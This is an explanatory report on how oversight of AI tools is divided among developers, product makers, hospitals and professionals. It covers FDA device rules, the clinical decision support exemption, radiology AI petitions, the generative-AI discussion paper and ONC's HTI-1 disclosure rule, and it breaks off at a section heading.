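# Who must oversee AI when the law binds its developer but not the professional who uses it

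## The chain from developer to patient, client or customer

Overseeing an AI system in professional work means testing it, monitoring its performance, checking its output and stopping it when it goes wrong. The professional may be a doctor, a lawyer or an employee who uses the output to serve someone else. Several parties stand between the company that trains a model and the person affected by the result. Many AI rules bind the company that makes a system but not the person who acts on its output. Older rules fill some of this gap, since licensing boards discipline professionals, employers direct their staff, and courts hear negligence claims. Even so, it is often unclear who must do the checking and whether that party is able to do it.

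### A hospital buys a chatbot

Take a hospital that buys a chatbot to advise its doctors, an example that Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, use to trace an AI system's suppliers. One company, the model developer, trains a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. A second company, the product maker, builds a clinical tool on that model. The hospital is the deploying organisation: it chooses the tool and puts it to work. A doctor reads the chatbot's advice and changes a prescription, and a patient takes the new dose. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, has the single word "deployer" for any person or body using an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. That can mean the hospital, or a doctor in sole practice.)

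The model developer knows the model's limitations and the ways it tends to fail, and can retrain it or change its safety filters, but it does not know what happens on the ward. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically understand the model but cannot tell how anyone will use it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, notes that developers keep updating models after release, so the system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

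The product maker is often a smaller company with less technical skill, yet it adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs. It picks the model, writes the chatbot's standing instructions and decides which hospital records the chatbot can read. It usually knows little about how the model was made because, according to Sheh and Geappen, most vendors of large models take a "trust us" approach and let customers trace almost nothing.

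The hospital controls the contract, the staffing, the local testing and the monitoring, but it cannot easily see how the product works inside. In Sheh and Geappen's example, the chatbot normally sends certain inputs to a model specialised in medicine. When that model is unavailable, the chatbot switches to a generic one, and the doctors see no sign of the change. The hospital can forbid such a silent switch, or insist on a warning, only if it knows about the second model.

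The doctor knows the patient and can refuse the AI's advice. But *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 paper, lists what a clinician cannot do: inspect the training data, alter an update, or detect alone that the cases now reaching the system differ from those it learned from. Most patients can do even less. Shelley Spence, the auditor general of Ontario, was better placed than most because she had just audited the province's AI scribes, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. She noticed that her own doctor was using one and, aware of the tools' possible shortcomings, asked the doctor to look over the transcript afterwards, as Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported.

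In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues named this general condition the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains that each party sees little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the user at the end of the chain may never learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. The risk may also arise from two components interacting, and appear only once the system is in use. A duty to disclose would deal with commercial secrecy, but not with risks that the supplier has not noticed or that appear only on the ward. The hospital therefore has to do some of the checking itself, whatever the developer publishes.

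A real chain of this kind became public in October 2024. OpenAI had trained Whisper, a speech-to-text model, and had advised against using it in "decision-making contexts" where errors could do serious damage. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, tuned Whisper on medical language and built a tool to transcribe and summarise appointments. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, Fortune (2024) reported, although researchers had found that Whisper sometimes invents text. Nabla knew of the problem and looked for invented text in clinicians' corrections to their notes and their written feedback, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. But the tool also erased the original audio, for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons" in ABC News'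 *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. Nabla therefore relied on clinicians to spot invented text when they had only their memory of the visit to check it against.

### Oversight, accountability and liability

Discussions of who is "responsible" for AI tend to confuse oversight duties, accountability and liability. An oversight duty is an obligation to test, monitor, check or stop a system before it does harm. Accountability means having to answer for a decision. Chaturvedi and colleagues take their account of it from Bovens's work on public accountability, in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. For a doctor, the forum might be a licensing board or a hospital committee. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm after it has happened.

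Suppose the chatbot's silent fallback leads to a wrong dose. The doctor signed the prescription and has to account for it. A court may order the doctor, the hospital or one of the companies to pay. Both can happen even if nobody had the job of noticing the fallback.

In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish control (the ability to intervene on a particular output) from oversight (the arrangements by which people govern the system's use), and both from final authority over the decision. The doctor has final authority and some control, but other people make most of the oversight arrangements. Xu and colleagues call the result a "responsibility paradox" because the doctor remains professionally accountable for decisions shaped by systems that the doctor did not design, cannot fully inspect and cannot govern alone.

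*Response to Sun and Colleagues*, a 2025 reply to an article on the ethics of AI-written clinical documents, argues that a clinician who reviews, edits and approves a document is unambiguously accountable for it, just as for one written without AI. This seems right about accountability, but it doesn't improve oversight. A patient can tell from the signature whom to ask about the note, but the doctor still lacks the erased recording, and the hospital still has no way of knowing that last week's update made the notes worse.

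Accountability also requires records. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), covers two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department gives them to staff for work that may involve patient information. In a sample of clinical prompts that staff had shared, the most common tasks were drafting notes and summarising care. VA leaders likened the tools to search engines and emphasised individual users' responsibility. But the department had no way to tag or trace notes that AI had helped write, so it could not readily detect or investigate patterns of error. This meant nobody could answer for the tools' performance across thousands of notes, even though a doctor could answer for a single one.

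Fear of penalties may discourage oversight. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces the evidence a regulator needs to punish it, while a firm that barely monitors it can plead ignorance. They do not measure how often firms act on this incentive.

A more familiar pattern is for each party to rely on the next one in the chain. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes developers who insist that their systems are merely tools, deploying organisations that point to marketing which promised more, and clinicians who are liable whether or not they followed the advice. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes fits this pattern. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators noticed errors in the notes from most of the products the province later approved. Nine of the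 20 approved systems made up information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026), and 11 of the 20 vendors had submitted no third-party audit report or security certification.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology that the evaluation tested scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the note. Falk may well be right about the newer products. But clinician review only works if it catches the errors, and a buyer who relies on it has passed the checking to the clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* places the accountability gap here, where each party assumes that another will catch the error.

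### Three patterns

In medicine, legal practice and ordinary business, a different link of the chain lacks AI-specific rules, but the people at that link usually still have duties. A medical board can discipline a doctor, a judge can sanction a lawyer and an employer can dismiss a clerk without any AI statute. Xu and colleagues similarly observe that even where clinical tools may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, national law on professional conduct, negligence and product liability still applies.

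In US medicine, the product may be regulated while the doctor's use of it is not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, regulates a product largely according to its intended use, the purpose its manufacturer states, and does not supervise how doctors use it. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single stated use. Xu and colleagues describe tools without medical-device certification that come to guide clinical action as working habits gradually change, without anyone deciding to deploy them for that purpose.

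Under federal rules for agencies' own use of AI, the safeguards required for a tool can depend on how the agency classifies it. The VA classed its Ambient AI Scribe, a purpose-built documentation tool, as "high-impact", which triggered requirements such as testing before deployment and human oversight. It did not classify its general chat tools that way, though staff were using them to write similar notes. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended evaluating the chat tools as high-impact too, and the department's Under Secretary for Health agreed.

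Legal practice reverses the medical arrangement. The lawyer is licensed and answers to a bar authority and the court, while the tool needs no approval. When a chatbot invents a precedent, the lawyer is before the judge, but the developer is not involved in the case. Sheh and Geappen use lawyers as their leading example of users who get into trouble because they cannot see where an output came from, even though handling other people's risks is part of a lawyer's job.

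Most business use of AI involves no licensed professional. An employee asks a model to summarise a complaint or draft a reply to a customer, and contracts among the model developer, any product maker and the employer largely determine who must check what. But a contract covers only the tool it names. Ontario's government, which employs 55,000 people and is in much the same position as a large company, had an agreement with Microsoft to keep data entered in Copilot Chat inside Canada and away from other organisations. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that 94% of staff use of popular generative AI sites between April and August 2025 went to sites other than Copilot Chat. Only 3% of staff had completed the voluntary training in responsible use. The customer or citizen at the end of such a chain has no licensing board to complain to and has signed none of the contracts.

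### How many professionals use AI

Four in five American doctors now use AI in their practices, going by the announcement in the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The survey behind it is a little more careful. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, and its 81% counts "any awareness or use" of AI. That figure is the sum of 72% who use at least one of 17 listed applications and 9% who were uncertain which AI applications their practice offers. The 72% is the better number to set beside the 38% of 2023, and it is still close to double. (The 9% deserve some attention of their own, since a doctor who does not know which AI tools are in the building is badly placed to oversee them.)

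Physicians mostly use AI for tasks other than diagnosis. Most commonly, 39% use it to summarize research and standards of care. About 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with a diagnosis.

Lawyers report similar levels of AI use. In a survey of more than 700 lawyers, 83% said they used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (June 2026). A larger survey by 8am (2026), a company that sells software to law firms, found that 69% of about 1,300 legal professionals used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 42% used tools built for legal work. They responded in September and October 2025, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), so the current figures are probably higher. Only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose tools, which suggests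 that many lawyers were using tools their firm had not chosen.

Rules and training inside firms lag behind. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 43% of respondents worked at firms with no formal AI policy and no plan to write one, and 9% worked at firms that enforced a written policy. More than half said their firm offered no training in responsible use and did not intend to. Individuals may find training elsewhere. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* reports that 34% of law firm attorneys had no training at all in 2026, down from 45% the year before. Among the physicians, 27% had none.

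The American Medical Association also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first on average, and 31% of respondents ranked them first. Monitoring of products after release came second. Closer oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA came third, ahead of oversight of tools that do not count as medical devices.

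## Where regulation of medical AI products stops

The FDA regulates products, so it has authority over an AI tool only if the tool counts as a medical device. Since 1976, US law has defined a device mainly by its purpose, as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, a 2023 analysis by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, attributes the definition's long life to this focus on how people are meant to use a product, regardless of the technology inside.

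The manufacturer sets the intended use, mostly through its labels and marketing, but the FDA can disagree. In July 2025 the agency warned WHOOP, which makes a wearable fitness tracker, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device. WHOOP replied that the feature was for wellness and did not diagnose anything. Six months later the FDA took a different view of what such a product is for, although the technology had not changed. Its new guidance described a very similar product as a wellness product, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026).

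### How the FDA reviews a device

A device's risk class, from Class I (low) to Class III (high), largely decides how much review it gets. AI tools commonly take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. If no comparable product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route. The FDA then assesses the product on its own merits and creates a new category, which later products can enter through a 510(k). Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

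Software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has taken two of these routes. In 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo authorisation to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines 22 measurements into a score for the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. MedTech Dive reported that the tool was the first AI tool for sepsis the agency had authorised. Two years later a competitor, Bayesian Health, needed only a 510(k), and the FDA's clearance letter (2026) placed its product in Class II.

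Clearance is weaker evidence of benefit than many patients might suppose. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that the AI models in devices used for patient care often have not been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. A hospital may therefore know how often the software agrees with an expert reader, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

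### The doctor's freedom to use it

FDA review covers the product, not the doctor's decisions. Congress wrote this limit into the FDA's governing statute. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024) (21 U.S.C. 396), nothing in the statute may limit a practitioner's authority to "prescribe or administer any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition" within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The reason is constitutional as well as medical. According to Health Law Advisor, states regulate the practice of medicine through their medical boards, and federal law is not supposed to duplicate their work.

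Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, and a doctor runs it on a child's. This is off-label use, meaning use outside the purpose the FDA reviewed, and section 396 protects it. The same section keeps the existing federal ban on manufacturers promoting unapproved uses, and the FDA can still restrict how a company sells or labels the device. The agency has not examined how the program performs on children, and the manufacturer may never have tested it on them. The state board can act against the doctor for poor judgement, but it cannot make anyone test the software.

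A general-purpose chatbot has no approved medical use for a doctor to depart from. If its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, it is probably not a medical device, and a doctor who pastes in a patient's laboratory results does not turn it into one. Health Law Advisor finds the same logic in an older FDA rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices. Under that rule, a hospital that bought general-purpose software for this job counted as a manufacturer only if it modified the software to do the job. Health Law Advisor expects the distinction to apply to medical software more widely. A company or hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a language model would then fall under device regulation, while a doctor who uses a chatbot in a browser would not, even if the same model gave all three the same answer.

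Much of what doctors do with AI can fall outside the regulation of medical AI products. For example, the most common use in the American Medical Association's survey, summarising research and standards of care, requires only a general chatbot.

### The four criteria

Software built specifically for clinicians can also escape review. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed clinical decision support from the definition of a device if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Lawyers call this software "non-device" decision support, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that describes for manufacturers how the agency intends to act.

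Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors. It may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which counts as a pattern. The FDA applies this criterion strictly. For example, a program that analyses five consecutive intervals between heartbeats and suggests follow-up testing is a device.

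The second criterion requires the software to work with medical information that clinicians ordinarily use, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The third requires it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. Software that gives a professional a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion, but software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers does not, even if the recommendations are good.

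The fourth criterion is the most important for the division of oversight. The software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. The FDA recommends that manufacturers meet this criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the software's inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also indicate when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

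Two of the FDA's examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a particular patient. One ranks chemotherapy drugs. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings on each drug's label, so it is exempt. The other ranks treatments for depression but does not supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, so it is a device. The distinction depends on what the program shows the doctor, not on how accurate its ranking is or how much harm a wrong drug would do. The manufacturer of the depression tool could apparently avoid review by adding the missing information.

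Developers are exempt from FDA review on the assumption that a professional will review the software's recommendations. The same advice is therefore regulated if it goes to a patient instead of a doctor. The statutory test is what the software is *intended* to enable, and a manufacturer that concludes its product meets the criteria can start selling it without asking the agency. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the software's explanation, but nobody has to show that doctors actually review the recommendations once the product is in use.

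This arrangement is reasonable for simple tools, such as an alert about two interacting drugs, because a doctor can look up the interaction in a minute. The arrangement is much less convincing for software that has learned its recommendations from data. The FDA wants the description of such software to let a doctor judge whether the data represent the doctor's own patients and whether the developer kept its validation data separate from its development data, but those are questions for a specialist reviewer. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that over several years FDA reviewers put every 510(k) submission under one radiology product code on hold, always for reasons that included weak testing methods or results. A doctor between appointments seems unlikely to find such weaknesses from a product label.

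Language models add a further difficulty. Arnold & Porter observe that, with or without AI, the FDA asks whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation. If the hospital chatbot that advises on doses reads only typed records, deals with nothing urgent and cites the guideline behind each suggestion, its maker can at least argue for exemption. The doctor can then check the guideline, which is valuable. But the citation does not prove that the model used the guideline to reach its advice, or show how the model behaves when a record is incomplete.

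Some critics think the FDA reads the exemption too narrowly. Epstein Becker Green was behind one of two petitions arguing that the agency's 2022 guidance went further than the statute allowed. A former FDA commissioner, writing for AEI, a Washington research institute, warned that FDA policy could hold back one of the most valuable uses of these tools, which is combining several streams of data alongside the patient's record. The objection has some force, since a tool that uses the whole record may well give better advice than one that uses a typed summary. But drawing on that much data also makes the tool harder to check.

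### What changed in January 2026

The FDA loosened its reading of the criteria on 6 January 2026, without first inviting public comment. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, while software that offered several options could be exempt. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The agency instead gives examples, each paired with similar software that it still intends to regulate.

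| Task | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk | Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Radiology report | Suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Back pain | Chooses a care pathway for chronic pain | Chooses one for acute pain after an injury |
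| Lung transplant | Estimates 90-day and one-year risk for planning | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

Some of the products in the middle column are still devices. The FDA is using enforcement discretion, meaning it has chosen not to enforce a rule, and it can reverse that choice without Congress. In several of the examples, the safeguard is again the professional, who "reviewed, revised, and finalized" the output before it was used.

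The change on urgent decisions is smaller than it first looked. In 2022 the FDA treated support for time-critical decisions as a failure of the third criterion. The January version dropped that general exclusion, but the agency now says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. An alert for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. The National Law Review pointed out that the first January version still contained the old language in at least one place and questioned whether this was an oversight. It evidently was, since the FDA removed the reference in a corrected version on 29 January.

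Arnold & Porter reported that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have led to a different conclusion. However, the FDA does discuss it in the text of 29 January, under the fourth criterion, and says that the bias grows in urgent situations because users cannot weigh other information properly. So the FDA accepts that clinicians sometimes cannot do the review on which the exemption depends. It treats a lack of time for that review as a reason to regulate the product, but does not do the same when a doctor has the time and skips the review.

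### Tools that hospitals build

A hospital with a few data scientists can build its own prediction tool and never sell it. It is not fully settled whether this makes the hospital a manufacturer. FDA rules excuse licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. In the agency's example, a doctor creates a smartphone app that records patients' heart signals. The doctor may share it with colleagues in the same group practice, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to doctors in general.

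Health Law Advisor doubts that this exemption covers a hospital that employs software engineers and takes advice from its physicians. The exemption makes sense because a state medical board already supervises the practitioner. Some states forbid corporations to practise medicine, so their boards do not supervise hospitals in that way, and no board is set up to inspect software written by engineers. The lawyers also point out that when hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices, the FDA declared that this was manufacturing, and Congress backed the agency in 2002. Their reading is persuasive, but it is a law firm's prediction and not a ruling on hospital AI.

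Enforcement has been light. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Corso, Kim and colleagues, a group that includes MIT researchers, describes health systems that know some of their decision support falls under FDA oversight. Ambiguous rules and "low-intensity enforcement" allow them to carry on as before. The group is most concerned about high-risk software that shapes the standard of care, and wants clearer guidance and public disclosure of the tools in use.

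In 2024, for example, MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using sepsis prediction tools the FDA had never reviewed, although the agency had said two years earlier that software producing such risk scores should be regulated as a device. One came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Some 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, and no formal system tracked its safety across sites.

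Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the tool on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They left out scores for patients whose clinicians had already stepped in, since those predictions came too late to help. The tool scored 63% on a measure of how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, where 50% is no better than chance. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the tool raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and an alerted patient had only a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. These figures describe an old version of the software, but they matter here because the hospital found the problem after the tool was in use. It had the patients' records and a team of researchers to analyse them, and many hospitals have no such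 team.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed an AI-based early warning system for sepsis, which Bayesian Health brought to market. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study covering more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Clinicians who respond to alerts may also differ in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole difference. The FDA cleared the product in April 2026, four years after the study. Under the terms of the clearance, it must not be the sole factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis, so even though the manufacturer has shown what the FDA required, the clinician still has to decide what each alert means.

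### The FDA refuses to relax review of radiology AI

Radiology software analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and needs review. Harrison.ai, which makes such software, petitioned the FDA on 22 October 2025 to exempt several types from the 510(k) requirement, including programs that help to detect or diagnose disease and programs that move urgent scans up the queue. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already held a 510(k) clearance for such a product could have launched others without a new one, provided that it monitored them after sale, trained users and met transparency requirements. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

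Harrison.ai's main argument is that delay harms patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033. It also says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, far less than in Europe or Asia-Pacific. A patient scanned at night in a rural hospital may wait a long time for a radiologist to read the scan. If software could flag more than 100 possible findings in the meantime, some patients would get treatment sooner.

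The FDA answered that a past clearance is weak evidence about the next product. Detecting an abnormality and scoring how suspicious it looks require different data and tests, and a company that did one well may not do the other well. The petition would also have let manufacturers judge the risk and write their own monitoring plans, with no way for the agency to evaluate them. Most public comments opposed the petition. RSNA, the radiologists' society, objected that it would admit entirely new kinds of product as well as modest updates.

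The FDA had put every submission under one product code on hold, and both sides cited this statistic. The agency took it to show that experienced manufacturers still make mistakes in testing. Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the FDA demands the wrong evidence, and would like studies of the software alone to replace costly ones in which many radiologists read many cases with and without it. The statistic cannot settle the dispute because it does not show how many of the held products had defects that could have hurt a patient and how many merely needed more paperwork.

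Harrison.ai had also claimed that radiologists readily notice when a change makes the software less safe. The FDA rejected this claim. A radiologist often does not know at the time whether the software's output is correct, and may find out only after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, telling a correct alarm from a false one can require a biopsy.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion. A doctor who reviews the basis for a recommended drug may not know the right answer either, and can discover the error only when the patient gets worse. Congress did choose to keep image analysis under FDA review and to exempt some software that works from text. But the FDA's reason for not trusting radiologists to catch errors by eye also applies to much of the software that Congress exempted.

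As an alternative, the FDA pointed Harrison.ai to predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes future updates in such a plan, and the FDA reviews the plan once, so that each planned update does not need its own submission. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said such plans do not change the standard of evidence for new multi-finding tools.

### Generative AI and the August 2026 discussion paper

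The usual method of review suits software that does one job and gives the same output for the same input, and generative AI does neither reliably. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might review devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that the paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses.

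*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts risk by how close the software comes to acting on its own and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It divides the first into four levels: non-directive, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The hospital chatbot would presumably count as non-directive when it summarises a guideline, and as directing an action when it tells the doctor to halve a dose. If it changed the prescription itself, it would move to a higher level, and the risk would depend heavily on the drug.

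This is a sensible way to rank products, but the ranking does not yet lead to any particular requirement. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk calls for, or how the scheme fits with Classes I to III. The FDA's paper also does not help a developer work out whether its product is a device at all, so a dangerous tool that meets the four criteria would still fall outside the grid.

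For testing before sale, the FDA took inspiration from the way doctors train and qualify. The FDA calls the approach "competency assessment", and it has two parts. In benchmarking, the manufacturer runs the product through standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour, rather as a medical student sits written exams. Clinical confirmation then checks whether the product works with real patients and in a real workflow. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five methods in order of increasing rigour:

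- running the product on past patients' data;
- "shadow deployment", where it runs alongside normal care without influencing it;
- conversations with standardised patients, people trained to play a case;
- having clinicians judge its outputs;
- prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time.

Not every product would need the last of these. Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks the two parts amount to the verification and validation that manufacturers already do. Her more serious complaint is that the paper skips an earlier step. The manufacturer must first define what counts as passing, and the FDA does not explain how to do this for software whose answers vary and whose behaviour may keep changing.

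The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. This could suit generative AI because current quality rules require new testing after release when the design changes, but a generative product can get worse without any identifiable change. The approach protects patients only if someone does the monitoring and can act on the results. Lenz says the agency has suggested similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them, and she suspects that some of the new controls would need new legal powers.

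Many of these products will rely on a model that another company trains and updates. The FDA says the product maker must evaluate the finished device. It asks how the maker should detect and respond to changes in the underlying model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that, depending on the change, the maker might only have to document it in its own quality system or might need the FDA's authorisation first. Such controls would have to detect changes like the hospital chatbot's silent switch to a generic model.

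The paper suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File" to give reviewers information about the model itself. The model developer would send the FDA confidential information, which might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a product maker could then refer to the file in its own application. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the product maker would still have to show independently that its product is safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported.

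Master files would fix part of the problem. The FDA could see facts that the model developer will not share with its customers, and the developer would not have to disclose trade secrets to dozens of small companies. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer with no particular interest in medicine could ignore it. And since the file is confidential, the product maker could be responsible for a device while knowing less about its main component than the FDA does, and the hospital and the doctor would know even less.

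The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away. The agency's earlier work on AI devices was slow. It published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance documents followed years later.

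## What developers must tell the people who use their systems

Disclosure rules require a developer to share some of what it knows so that the next party in the chain can check the system. The confidential master files in the FDA's discussion paper would inform the regulator but not the buyer. A hospital deciding whether to trust a chatbot's dosing advice also needs information, preferably before it signs the contract.

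The hospital needs to know which patients the developer tested the system on. A sepsis alert trained on data from a university hospital, where nurses take blood samples often, may miss cases in a small hospital where nurses take them less often. The hospital also needs error rates for separate groups of patients, because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a tool misses 5% of cases among nine-tenths of patients and 25% among the rest. Its overall miss rate is 7%, and a hospital that sees only that figure can't tell that the tool misses a quarter of cases in the smaller group.

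A list of known failures helps reviewers know where to look. If a transcription tool tends to invent text during long pauses, a doctor can reread those parts of the note first. The hospital also needs to know when the tool changes, because its test results apply only to the version it tested. Even a careful trial would be unreliable for a chatbot that silently falls back on a generic model.

### The US rule on AI in health records

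The United States briefly had a rule that covered most of this. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Taking part is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. ONC (2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having certified software.

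ONC's 2023 rule HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability) added a duty to explain predictive tools, starting in January 2025. It covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a leaflet for clinicians, gives as examples sepsis scores, forecasts of missed appointments and language models that write clinical notes. The rule applied regardless of a tool's intended use, so it covered much software that the FDA does not regulate.

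For each predictive tool it supplied, the developer had to fill in 31 "source attributes", a set that people in the field often call a model card. The attributes fall into nine groups, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh. Several groups describe what the tool produces, its purpose, and the uses its developer cautions against. Others come closer to evidence, such as those on the training data, the steps taken to make the tool fair, any external validation, and the measured performance. The developer also had to explain how it would maintain and update the tool.

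HTI-1 also gave developers a full oversight duty, because it required them to act on risks as well as describe them. They had to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, under eight headings: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They also had to set policies for how they acquired and used data, and publish a summary of their risk management.

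The rule bound the company that sold the certified record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the company did not have to include predictive tools, but had to supply the attributes if it did. When a hospital built its own tool or bought one elsewhere, the record software had to provide fields for the same information, but its developer did not have to fill them in. A model developer that sold no certified software had no duty to the hospital under the rule.

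ONC told clinicians that some attributes on a card might read "unknown" and that they should treat such gaps as a signal about the tool's quality. The hospital decided which staff could see the cards, and nobody had to read them.

### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

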